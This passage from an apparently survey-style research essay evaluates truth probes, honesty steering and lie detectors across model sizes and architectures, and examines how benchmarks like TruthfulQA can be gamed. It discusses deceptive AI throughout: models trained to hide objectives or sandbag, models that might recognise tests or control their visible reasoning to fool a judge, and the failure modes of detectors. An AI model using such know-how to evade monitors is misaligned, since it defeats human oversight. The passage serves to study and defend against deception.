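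The table gives the average AUROC. A contrast pair is a question written out twice, once with each of its two possible answers. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which the two answers are opposites, without using truth labels.

| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
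| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Mamba scores at least as high in every row. Most of the gaps are small, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind, so the results don't establish that recurrent models are easier to probe. They do show that a recurrent model's residual stream can contain the right answer while the model gives a wrong one.

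The transformer, BTLM, did better than Mamba on a related test. To detect when a model had switched from "Alice" to "Bob" behaviour, Paulo and colleagues combined the probe scores from all layers and measured how unusual each combination was. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.85 for BTLM and 0.76 to 0.82 for Mamba. In both tests, the models had been trained to make errors in response to a keyword, so the experiment provides little evidence about lies that a model tells for a reason.

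### Truth probes on hybrids

Hybrid models alternate recurrent or linear-attention layers with ordinary attention layers. One example is Qwen3.5, whose 35B-A3B version uses ordinary attention in ten of its 40 layers and Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in the other 30 (Yap, 2026, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*).

The Qwen3.5 family therefore provides good evidence that truth probes work on hybrids. In Wu and Wei's main comparison, its dense models had the lowest error at 8 billion parameters, and their error fell fastest with size. ("Dense" there means only that a model is not a mixture of experts.) Deception probes also did well on Qwen3.5 models in tests by Cooney and colleagues.

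Wu and Wei also probed Nemotron-H, a family that mixes Mamba layers with attention. Its error falls as a power of model size, with an exponent α of 0.42, so each doubling in size multiplies the error by 0.75. That is within the range of the other families, but the fit uses only two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a power law with two constants fits any two points exactly. Wu and Wei list a 47B version among the models they probed, but the fit does not include it, though a third point would have provided the first real test of the law in this family.

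Among hybrids that also use a mixture of experts, the last-token probe's error was about twice as high on Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B (0.092) as on Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (0.044). The models differ in their training data and methods as well as in their layers, so these figures cannot show whether linear attention makes truth easier or harder to read. Testing that would require two models with the same data, size and training, one with recurrent layers and one without.

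### When to steer a hybrid

Yap steered Qwen3.5 35B-A3B as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The strongest vector increased autonomy, the tendency to act without asking. Yap compared adding this vector to the prompt's tokens, to the tokens the model generated, or to both. The table gives averages over 50 tasks with the vector at the same strength.

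| Tokens steered | Requests for help | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Generated tokens only | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Both | 0.12 | 2.10 |

Steering only the generated tokens had no statistically significant effect. Yap concludes that the model chooses an action while processing the prompt and carries that choice forward in the recurrent state. But the experiment doesn't isolate the recurrent state, because the ten attention layers can also attend to the altered prompt tokens and Yap did not run the same test on an ordinary transformer.

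The timing of steering could still matter for honesty research. When Nguyen and colleagues steered models to admit what had influenced their answers, they added the vector only to generated tokens, and steering barely affected Qwen-3.5 9B on two of the three question sets. Steering the prompt as well might have worked better. But steering also barely affected Gemma-3 4B, which is not a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, so recurrence is at most part of the explanation.

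As in transformers, high probe accuracy here did not guarantee that steering would work. Yap's probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools used the same layer and fitted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Steering with the tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, but steering with the risk vector only suppressed its activity.

Truth vectors have had some success in a hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B, one of three models that Sadeghi and Becker steered on TruthfulQA. It is less clear whether head-level methods carry over, because most layers in such a model have no ordinary attention heads. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), linear attention in hybrids helps build the query that determines what to retrieve, and ordinary attention retrieves it. Shifting only the ordinary heads would leave the query-building step untouched.

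### Several residual streams

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a design that widens the residual stream into several parallel ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, analysed DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and four streams of 4,096 entries each. Every attention or expert block updates them as follows:

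X' = M·X + wᵀ·F(r·X)

X holds the four streams as rows. The four read weights, r, combine them into one input for the block, F. The four write weights, w, distribute the block's output across the streams, and the matrix M mixes the old streams. M has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1. These constraints keep signals from growing out of control during training.

Suppose a block's read weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Adding a steering vector v to the first stream changes the block's input by 0.6v, while adding it to the fourth changes nothing until a later block reads that stream. A researcher has at least four options:

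| Where to add the vector | Effect on the next block's input | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | v times that stream's read weight | Mixing may spread it to other streams |
| All four streams equally | v times the sum of the read weights | Mixing leaves it unchanged, because each row of M adds up to 1 |
| The block's combined input | Exactly v | It reaches the streams only through the block's output |
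| A different vector in each stream | The weighted sum of the four vectors | Mixing blends the vectors |

These effects are approximate for the first, second and fourth options, because the model computes r, w and M from the streams. Steering can therefore change these weights, much as it can change which experts an MoE model uses.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the choice of stream would matter. A typical block relies mainly on about two of the four streams, and which two changes with depth. The first two streams dominate reading at 32 of the 44 sites in layers 0–21, and the other two dominate at 36 of the 42 sites in layers 22–42. The later layers also do little mixing between streams, so a vector added to the first stream halfway through the model could mostly stay in that stream, to which later blocks give little weight.

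Probing is simpler because a probe can take all four streams at once, as a list of 16,384 numbers. Reading only one could miss information, because the streams point in different directions (their average cosine similarity is 0.40 after the first layer) and even the less-used ones matter. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest write weights for each token, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, although MMLU scores did not change. Layer-contrast decoding would also need a rule for combining the streams before it could turn an early layer into a prediction.

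Small models may be a poor guide to these choices. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of models with 120 and 360 million parameters where one stream dominated. Steering that stream might work well in those models but fail in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Other developers have also changed the design. Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams but replaces the mixing matrix with the identity matrix, so a vector added to one stream would reach the others only through the blocks' outputs.

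## How much of the success or failure comes from the way it is measured?

Some of the reported gains on TruthfulQA could come from surface features of its answers, chance or uneven tuning, and the same problems can hide real gains. The choice of baseline matters even more, because steering often beats an unmodified model but did not beat telling the model what to do in three broad comparisons.

### Scoring well without knowing the truth

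In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, the wrong answers to a question are often paraphrases of each other. If two options say in different words that a song is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple decision tree based on such tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. (TurnTrout is the forum name of the researcher Alex Turner.)

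This trick works only if the model sees all the options together. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the original MC1 scores each answer separately, but many testers now list the options in the prompt and ask the model to pick one. The benchmark's creators found that models' scores on the old version and the new two-option version were very highly correlated, and nearly all models did better on the new one. They concluded that models had not been exploiting the trick much. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because random guessing gets 50% with two options but only 20% with five.

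The two-option version has cues of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, fitted a logistic regression to six features of each answer's wording, including its length, its hedging and its number of negations. From these features alone, without the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Leaving out the number of negations lowered this to 62.5%. According to the project's web page, 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones open with a negation. This difference is natural in a benchmark about misconceptions, where "no" is often the right answer, but it means that a model could score about 59.5% by choosing the answer that opens with a negation and guessing when both or neither do.

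*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on the answer options alone reached 83% on the two-option version. The paper notes that a model that also sees the question may not use such shortcuts.

The risk is greater for methods fitted to TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that if models were given examples from it, their scores would overstate their truthfulness elsewhere. Inference-time intervention and the RARE experiments on mixture-of-experts models both compute their directions from labelled TruthfulQA answers. Testing on different TruthfulQA questions does not remove the risk, because those questions contain the same cues.

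Suppose a vector only makes a model favour negation, by adding 2 to the log-probability of any answer that begins with "No". The true answer "No, cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" rises from −21 to −19 and overtakes a false answer at −20. The model gains a point without becoming better at telling true from false. The same vector would make it lose points on questions where the true answer is "Yes", but TruthfulQA has fewer of those.

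Namjoo and colleagues showed that classifiers learn such cues. They wrote a test in which the false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length typical of TruthfulQA's true ones. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the two-option TruthfulQA scored 26.7% on this test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They then removed the pairs that contributed most to the cues, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. After training on this cleaned set, the same kind of classifier scored 45.0%. Running this test on a steered model would show whether its truth vector relies on the same cues.

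A second benchmark is a useful check only if it lacks a similar flaw. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a popular hallucination test, Namjoo and colleagues found that false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so a method that merely favours short answers would do very well on it.

### Truthful but uninformative

Free-text answers avoid these cues, but "No comment" counts as truthful, so a steering vector can raise the truthfulness score just by making a model evasive. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 with its best prompt, 58% of its answers were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%.

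The combined score has the opposite problem. It can rise just because a model refuses less often, as with DoLa on LLaMA-33B, so readers need both scores.

The reference answers are also open to dispute. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher a pair of reference answers to each of 100 questions and asked which one was true. The researcher disagreed with them on 7, though they suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

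### How many questions does a comparison need?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions researchers could have asked, so its score has a sampling error. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error is:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 41% on 200 questions, as in the RARE experiments, has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 34% to 48%. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the same score would have a standard error of 1.7 points.

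Comparing two scores adds their errors together. If a model answers one set of 200 questions without steering and another set with it, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. The number of questions needed to detect a gain is:

n = 7.84 × V / gain²

V is the variance of the difference for a single question. The constant gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 41% to 43%, V is 0.41 × 0.59 + 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.487, so each version of the model would need to answer about 9,500 questions, more than eleven times the number in TruthfulQA.

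Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which gives both versions the same questions and analyses the difference on each one. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and this variation affects two separate averages but largely cancels when the questions are the same. In terms of the correlation r between the two versions' scores on individual questions:

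SE² of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B

A steered model usually gives the same answer as the unsteered one, so the correlation r between their scores is high, and the standard error of the gain is much smaller than if the scores were independent. The gain depends only on the questions where steering changes the result. If steering turns 6% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, the gain is 2 percentage points, and V, the variance of the per-question change in score, is 0.10 − 0.02², or about 0.10.

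| Comparison | Questions needed to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 9,500 per version |
| Same questions, 6% corrected and 4% spoiled | 1,950 |
| Same questions, 3% corrected and 1% spoiled | 780 |

Even when the same questions are used with and without steering, the full TruthfulQA can reliably detect a 2-point gain only if steering changes very few other answers. If steering changes 10% of the results on 200 questions, the paired 95% interval extends about 4.4 points each way. A study of that size that finds no effect on a new model may therefore have missed a gain or loss of four points.

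The largest results in earlier sections, including RARE's gains of 12.5 to 23.5 points, are well outside these margins, but many smaller ones are not. SLED's MC1 gains of 0.5 to 3.8 points would often be inconclusive for a single model. All 14 models improved, which is stronger evidence, but not as strong as 14 independent results, because the models answered the same questions and a scoring method that rewards length could have raised all their scores.

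A test with related questions is also less precise than one with the same number of unrelated questions. In Miller's example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Similarly, the 5,918 question-answer pairs that Li and colleagues used to train their probes come from only 817 questions.

Evaluations often omit statistical corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

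### The best of many settings

Trying many settings and reporting the best one turns noise into apparent gains. Suppose none of 14 steering strengths has any real effect, and each measured gain has a standard error of 2.2 points, as in the paired comparison on 200 questions. If the errors are independent, the best of the 14 will appear to gain 3.8 points on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring strengths give similar results, but also searching over layers increases it.

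Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on some questions and reporting the score on others. But a comparison between methods is still unfair if they search thoroughly for the new method's best settings and run the baseline with the defaults from an older paper. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, changing ITI's strength from 15 to 10 raised its MC1 score on Llama-2-7B-Chat by three points, which is more than some new methods gain over their baselines.

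A method can also seem to fail on a new model because researchers tuned it too little, for instance by copying a layer number that does not suit that model. A failed transfer is convincing only if the researchers searched as widely for good settings on the new model as the method's inventors did on the original.

### Does steering beat a prompt?

Most studies of truthfulness steering compare a steered model with the same model without steering. Prompting the model to be truthful is a more demanding baseline, since anyone who wants a more truthful model could do that instead.

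*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method was meant to make the models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose each steering strength and the other half to test it.

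Prompting averaged 0.894, the best steering method 0.543 and difference of means 0.239. Steering with the weights of a linear probe averaged 0.098, although the same probes detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.940. Prompting's lead was larger in the 9B model than in the 2B model. At layer 20, prompting scored 0.73 against 0.51 for the best steering method in the 2B model, and 1.08 against 0.63 in the 9B model. Larger models may follow instructions better, so steering could fall further behind prompting as models grow, even if the effect of steering stays the same.

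*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) covers a much wider range of side effects, with eleven measures that include fluency, mathematics, bias and TruthfulQA accuracy. It tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on the same two Gemma models. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the main prompting method without also causing more side effects on average.

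The table shows three of the methods on Gemma-2-2B. A-PSR is a learned method that steers every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. Scores in the first two columns are on a scale of 0 to 2. The last column shows the share of the overall improvement that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Improvement kept in other languages |
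|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 46% |

Prompting succeeded with only one version of the prompt, while most of the steering methods had 14 strengths to choose from, so uneven tuning does not explain its success. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the test data to choose one strength per method for some comparisons, which would favour steering. The result depends little on how they weighted the side effects. They tried a million random weightings for each model, and in at least 99.8% of them no other method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than prompting. When the weightings put most of the emphasis on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

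The choice of layer may have lowered steering's scores. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer method in both models, but that layer is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model. In *AxBench*, difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.178 at layer 20, though the two layers were tested on different sets of concepts. Even the higher score was less than half of prompting's.

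Prompting's lead also extends beyond Gemma. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting beat steering overall on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But steering did well on broad goals. On the broadest goals for language style, steering with difference of means scored 2.98 out of 4 in Gemma, compared with 2.72 for a plain prompt and 2.60 for a prompt with three examples. In Qwen and Llama, it beat the plain prompt but not the one with examples. When the goal was to include a particular expression, such as "(i.e.,", the steering method's score in Gemma fell to 0.14, while both prompts scored above 3.

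Honesty is a broad goal, so steering may compare better for honesty than these averages suggest, but none of the three studies tested this. An instruction to mention a bridge is also easy to follow, whereas a model told to be truthful may still repeat a myth that it represents as fact.

### Steering Gemini towards the truth

A Google DeepMind project compared steering with prompting on TruthfulQA. Turner and Mark Kurzeja used BiDPO, which trains a vector by gradient descent so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong one less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse. They chose BiDPO because difference-of-means vectors worked well on Gemini 1.0 but, according to early evidence, not on Gemini 1.5.

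On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a steering vector trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 points, while putting the same questions and their answers in the prompt raised it by only 4. After Google updated the model, steering still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the 256 examples in the prompt now raised it to 95%. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result "largely negative".

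BiDPO transferred well to the new version when measured against the unmodified model, with a gain of 17.6 points, up from 16 on the old version. A study that used only this baseline would have reported a success, but BiDPO failed when compared with prompting, because the new version was much better at learning from examples.

On the first version, a judge model preferred the steered model's free-text answers 56.6% of the time. On the second, the researchers rated pairs of answers without knowing which was which, and rated the steered ones slightly worse. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore rose by more than 17 points, but the model's written answers did not improve. Turner and Kurzeja suspected that the vector had learned simple patterns in TruthfulQA. The model could have learned the same patterns from the examples in the prompt, so the 95% is not clear evidence of greater truthfulness either.

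Two of their other problems show how easily such measurements go wrong. A large apparent gain on HaluEval came from an error that had reversed the correct answer to every question. They also found that, with only 256 validation questions, a gain had to be around 10 points to stand out from the noise, which made small improvements hard to find and build on.

### When steering might still be the better choice

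Users can adjust the strength of steering, whereas a prompt has one level of effect unless someone rewrites it. Yang and colleagues consider steering useful for this reason. A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, so it could suit a user who needs a strong effect and can accept more side effects.

The other argument, made in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, is that a sufficiently deceptive model might ignore an instruction to be honest, while steering acts on its activations directly. The comparisons with prompting cannot test this, because they used cooperative models and harmless goals. A relevant test would use models trained to hide something and to deny it even when told to be honest, like the ones Cooney and colleagues built to test lie detectors. It would measure whether steering makes them admit the truth more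 often than the best available prompt does.

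## What can be concluded for large models from tests on small open ones?

Tests on small open models give good reason to expect that larger models' activations will also separate true statements from false ones. They are weaker evidence that a particular procedure will detect lies in a larger model, and poor evidence of how accurate a probe will be or how large an effect steering will have. Tests on large models are mostly consistent with this, but they cover prompting and fine-tuning much better than steering.

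### Signal, procedure and effect size

A reader might draw three separate conclusions about a large model from a test on a small one, and the evidence for them differs. If a deception probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on a model with 8 billion parameters, the reader might conclude that the activations of a 400-billion-parameter model also differ between lies and honest answers, that the same procedure would find the difference there, or that the resulting probe would score about 0.95.

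It is fairly safe to assume that large models also have a truth signal for simple factual statements. Wu and Wei could read truth from every model family they tested, including MoE and hybrid models, and accuracy usually rose with model size. Larger models also learn more facts, so it would be surprising if the signal vanished just beyond the sizes tested. The inference is weaker for lies, because most experiments prompt the model to lie, and a model that deceives without being prompted to may represent deception differently.

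The usual procedure may miss the signal even if it exists. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoo and Skapars found information about sandbagging that an ordinary role-play probe had missed. The same could happen in a model of any size.

Effect sizes are the hardest results to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Within one model family, results from smaller models can predict a probe's error at the next size up fairly well if the dataset and probe type stay the same. There is no comparable scaling law for steering, and researchers disagree even about whether its effect grows or shrinks as models get larger.

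A method that fails on a small model will fail for the same reason on a larger one only if the cause is still present. If a probe's training data don't separate lying from disobeying an instruction, using the same data with a larger model will probably produce a probe that confuses the two as well. Probes commonly score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, all five linear probes tested did so on at least one new dataset. But if a method fails because a small model lacks some ability, it may succeed on a larger one.

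### Lie detectors on the largest open models

Cooney and colleagues' study of 31 models includes some of the largest open MoE models, so large and small models can be compared directly. Besides their two probes, they tested GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge. It read each model's written reasoning and answer, without the prompt that had asked for honesty or lying, and rated how likely the answer was to be a lie. The table gives balanced accuracy on prompted lies. The capability index combines results from many benchmarks.

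| Model | Capability index | Apollo-style probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Both probe procedures work on the large models, but their accuracy on a small model is at best a rough estimate of their accuracy on a large one. Both were less accurate on Kimi-K2.6 than on Qwen3.5-4B, by 0.05 for the Apollo-style probe and 0.09 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Choosing between them by their accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B would have meant using the less accurate one on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

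A detector that fails on some models can work on newer ones. The judge does little better than guessing on Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B, which do not normally write out their reasoning before answering, but it is the best detector on every newer model in the table. This success may not last. Cooney and colleagues did not ask the models to hide lies from the judge, and they warn that more capable models may be better at controlling what their reasoning reveals.

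Parameter count can also be a poor guide to which models suit research on lying about hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about behaviours they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, while two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so in at most 2.5%. Many researchers have built deceptive test models from Llama-3.3-70B. If it can't reliably report its own behaviour, a detector that relies on self-reports may fail on it and still work on a smaller, newer model.

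These results cover only prompted lies. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide something were all the same size, so nobody knows whether the probes' poor results on trained lies would improve in larger models.

### Honesty methods on production models

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, Anthropic compared methods on 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly digest of safety papers, the models were initially honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning them on unrelated examples of honest answers raised this to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. To detect lies, Anthropic asked the models to classify their own statements, which gave an AUROC of 0.82, or 0.88 after honesty fine-tuning.

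Truth probes and honesty steering vectors did worse than these simpler methods. Cooney and colleagues add that Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same study. In their own results, probes usually did better on more capable open models, so greater capability alone is unlikely to explain the poor performance, and the kind of dishonesty may matter more.

The ranking of methods therefore seems to transfer better than their scores do. Prompting also beat steering in the broad comparisons on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, although those tests did not measure honesty.

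Fine-tuning has also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked, then tested whether they would admit to hidden objectives. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that 770 training examples raised the F1 score for detecting a hidden objective from 0 to 0.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of real cases that are flagged. The training did not stop the model from pursuing the objective.

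Google's consistency training is one of the few methods with results on both small open models and a production model. It teaches a model to respond the same way with or without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's mistaken opinion. One version matches the model's outputs and another matches its activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes tests on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching outputs worked much better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). It cut their success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, compared with 38.1% for matching activations.

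### Censored models as a natural test

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had made dishonest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests that they had the knowledge.

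Casademunt and colleagues tuned each method on 10 questions and tested it on 90 others, using Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably:

- Few-shot prompting put 16 truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions in the model's context.
- Next-token completion removed the chat format and had the model continue a text in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer.
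- Fine-tuning used general examples of honesty that did not mention the censored topics.

With fine-tuning, the 8B model revealed 73% of the relevant facts over ten attempts per question, up from 26%. Steering was not among the most reliable methods, although the researchers had tuned its layer and strength.

The researchers then tried few-shot prompting and next-token completion on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. All three models began with honesty scores below 30 out of 100, and both methods raised the scores substantially. This is evidence that large censored models also have the suppressed knowledge and that prompting can bring it out. The researchers did not test steering or fine-tuning because the models were too large for their equipment, so the results don't show whether a truth vector would also work.

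It is also unclear how long the prompting methods will keep working. Even examples of ordinary chat, unrelated to truthfulness, made answers noticeably more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long context may weaken censorship that developers trained mainly on single questions. If so, a developer could block these methods by training on longer conversations, whatever the model's size.

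Probes had mixed results on the two smaller models. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate, and then used them to detect false answers about censored topics. On the 8B model, the probe was about as accurate as asking the model to classify the answer, but on the 32B model it was less accurate. Only the 8B model accepts images, so the models differ in more than size, and these results are not evidence that probes get worse relative to asking the model as models grow.

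### What the Gemini probes add

Google uses probes in Gemini, but to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not dishonesty by the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash were about as accurate as asking a Gemini model to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error fell further when Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores, though the error bars were wide.

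The main difficulty was long inputs. In an invented example, a probe averages token scores, and a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4, while every other token scores −1. In a 100-token request, the average is 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token request, the average is about −0.98, so the probe misses the same passage. Kramár and colleagues handled long inputs better with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. An honesty probe that averages over an agent's long transcript could miss a single lie in the same way, even if it worked perfectly on short answers from a small model.

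The Gemini results show that probes can be accurate enough, and use little enough compute, for a production model. They are weaker evidence about lying, because a person can usually judge from the text whether a request seeks help with an attack, while labelling a lie also requires evidence of what the model represents as true. Kramár and colleagues also found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

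### Fixes developed on small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is the most systematic attempt to transfer honesty methods from small models to larger ones. In the study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 used small open models to invent training methods for ten problems. Unlike probes and steering vectors, these methods change a model's parameters, but the study is still a useful test of small-model research.

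For deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B. They tried to improve its scores on three parts of MASK without seeing the test questions. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the methods human researchers proposed. For example, a rise from 0.40 to 0.91 would close 85% of the gap between 0.40 and 1.00 (0.51/0.60). The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

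The selected deception method also reduced deception in a model 4.5 times as large, both on DeceptionBench, a benchmark the agents had not used, and in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Across the ten problems, the larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

These gains may be smaller elsewhere, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a small model with plenty of room to improve for each problem. They also used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so Petri is the cleaner test. Instruction-following scores fell by about 10 to 12 points for several problems, including deception, and the capability check used only 200 test prompts, so it could not reliably reject drops of that size. A model 4.5 times the size of Gemma-2-2B still has only about 10 billion parameters.

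Chen and colleagues started new searches for much larger models instead of reusing the fixes. Agents working directly on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B reduced all ten problems together. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. These results are evidence that the search procedure works on large models, but they don't show that a fix found on a 2-billion-parameter model would work on Opus.

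### The case for and against small models

Researchers can try far more ideas on small models than on large ones. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, each with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, or roughly 800 GPU-hours in total. A search that broad would be impractical on most large models. Because small models take less compute to train, researchers can also repeat an experiment to measure noise and fit a trend across several model sizes.

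Open models and code also let outsiders find mistakes. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error in Apollo Research's code when they tried to reproduce the published result. They also used a model to check WMDP, which researchers have used to build tests of lying and sandbagging. The model flagged about 30% of the questions because the listed answer was wrong or ambiguous, or because no option was correct. Errors like these can affect results more than a moderate change in model size.

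Results from small models may not hold for large ones because the models differ in ability and training. A model can't lie about a fact it never learned, and the smallest models often deceive clumsily even when told to. A production model may also have gone through much more reinforcement learning, which could change why and how it deceives.

It is also hard to label examples of deception reliably. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a proper test needs clear examples of strategic deception, the kind that poses the most serious risks, and that such examples are hard to produce. Fine-tuning a model to say something false may not produce one. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to represent the sky as green, or may be repeating a learned response. They surveyed seven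 families of models built to misbehave and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Requiring proof of the hidden belief biases the test in a different way, because researchers can confirm a lie only if some method already reveals what the model believes. The test therefore leaves out the best-hidden lies. A highly capable model might also recognise the test and lie more obviously there than in ordinary use. Tests on a small model that cannot do this would overstate the detector's reliability.

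These objections matter a great deal for claims about strategic lies but little for the claim that simple factual truth is readable. Small models are well suited to comparing procedures, finding flaws in training data and estimating trends, but a detector that passes every test on them could still miss a larger model's deliberate deception.

### A test procedure

Researchers could make extrapolation more reliable with a fixed procedure:

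1. Test at least three sizes in each of two model families, plus one MoE model. Two sizes cannot reveal whether a trend is smooth. Hopkins and colleagues, whose lie-detector study Anthropic published, found that larger models were generally better at detecting lies, but not at every step up in size.
2. Include lies with motives that are absent from the training data, and check under neutral conditions that each model gives the correct answer.
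3. Choose the layer, training data and threshold on separate tuning questions, then freeze them. The rule for choosing a layer can stay fixed across models even if the layer number changes. Chen and colleagues required something similar, since their agents had to file a full description of each method before seeing its results.
4. Tune a prompting baseline on the same questions, with as much effort.
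5. Before testing the next size, write down the expected result, a range around it and the result that would count as failure.
6. Run the final test once.
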